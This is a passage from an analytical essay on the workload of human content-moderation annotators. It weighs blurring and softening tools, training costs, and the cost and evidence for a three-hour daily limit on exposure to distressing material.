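Even an obvious violation may need a closer look if the annotator has to choose a sub-category. A blurred image might clearly show a dead body but not whether the person died violently, and Lewitzka and colleagues' guidelines treated those as separate violations. A team could have annotators screen blurred images and reveal only the ones they need to classify in detail, but fewer images would stay blurred under a taxonomy with more distinctions.

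Softening text can also remove details that annotators need to label it correctly. In the landlord post discussed earlier, an annotator has to know that the target is refugees, because the definition covers only protected groups. If software replaced "rats" with a milder insult, the severity would fall from level two to level one. Participants in Park and colleagues' study rated comments as less severe when they used the tool. Annotators can reveal the original words, but those whose pay depends on accuracy have good reason to do so every time.

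Detailed guidelines also make rotation more expensive, because everyone who shares the difficult items needs the full training. In the hypothetical project described earlier, a year's training and retraining cost $600 per person, so training four more people to share one annotator's work costs $2,400 in the first year. People who apply the rules only one day a week may also forget rarely used clauses.

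### The cost of a three-hour limit

Suppose a company needs 14,400 reviews of distressing items a day, each taking 60 seconds, or 240 hours of work in total. Thirty annotators could do this in eight-hour shifts, but the company would need 80 if it limited each annotator to three hours of this work a day. The cost depends mainly on what those 80 annotators do for the other five hours of their shifts.

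| Arrangement | Wages per distressing review | Annotator's daily pay |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | $0.25 | $120 |
| Three-hour limit, then other useful work | $0.25 | $120 |
| Three-hour limit, then paid rest | $0.67 | $120 |
| Three-hour limit, then sent home unpaid | $0.25 | $45 |

Training the extra 50 people would cost $30,000 in the first year, or less than one cent per review over 250 working days. The limit is therefore cheap for a company with enough harmless material to fill the rest of the shift. A small project that labels only violent videos has no such material, so it must either pay much more per label or leave annotators with less income.

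If annotators were limited to three hours, each would label 284 tweets without criteria but only 159 with them, at the speeds Hou's annotators reported. The detailed criteria would therefore require 79% more annotators. If the limit were instead fifty tweets, each annotator would spend longer looking at the same harmful material, taking 57 minutes with the criteria and 32 minutes without them.

The surveys provide little reason to choose three hours. Gauthier and colleagues' international moderators already averaged three hours a day, yet about a quarter scored above the cut-off for PTSD, and their hours of exposure did not predict their symptoms. The limit would also make no difference to annotators who see mostly harmless items. If a fifth of the items are distressing and all items take equally long, an eight-hour shift includes only 1.6 hours of distressing material. A company could test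 the limit by randomly assigning teams to two, three or four hours a day, with the same pay and useful work for the rest of the shift. It could then compare the teams' symptoms and the number of people who leave over a year.
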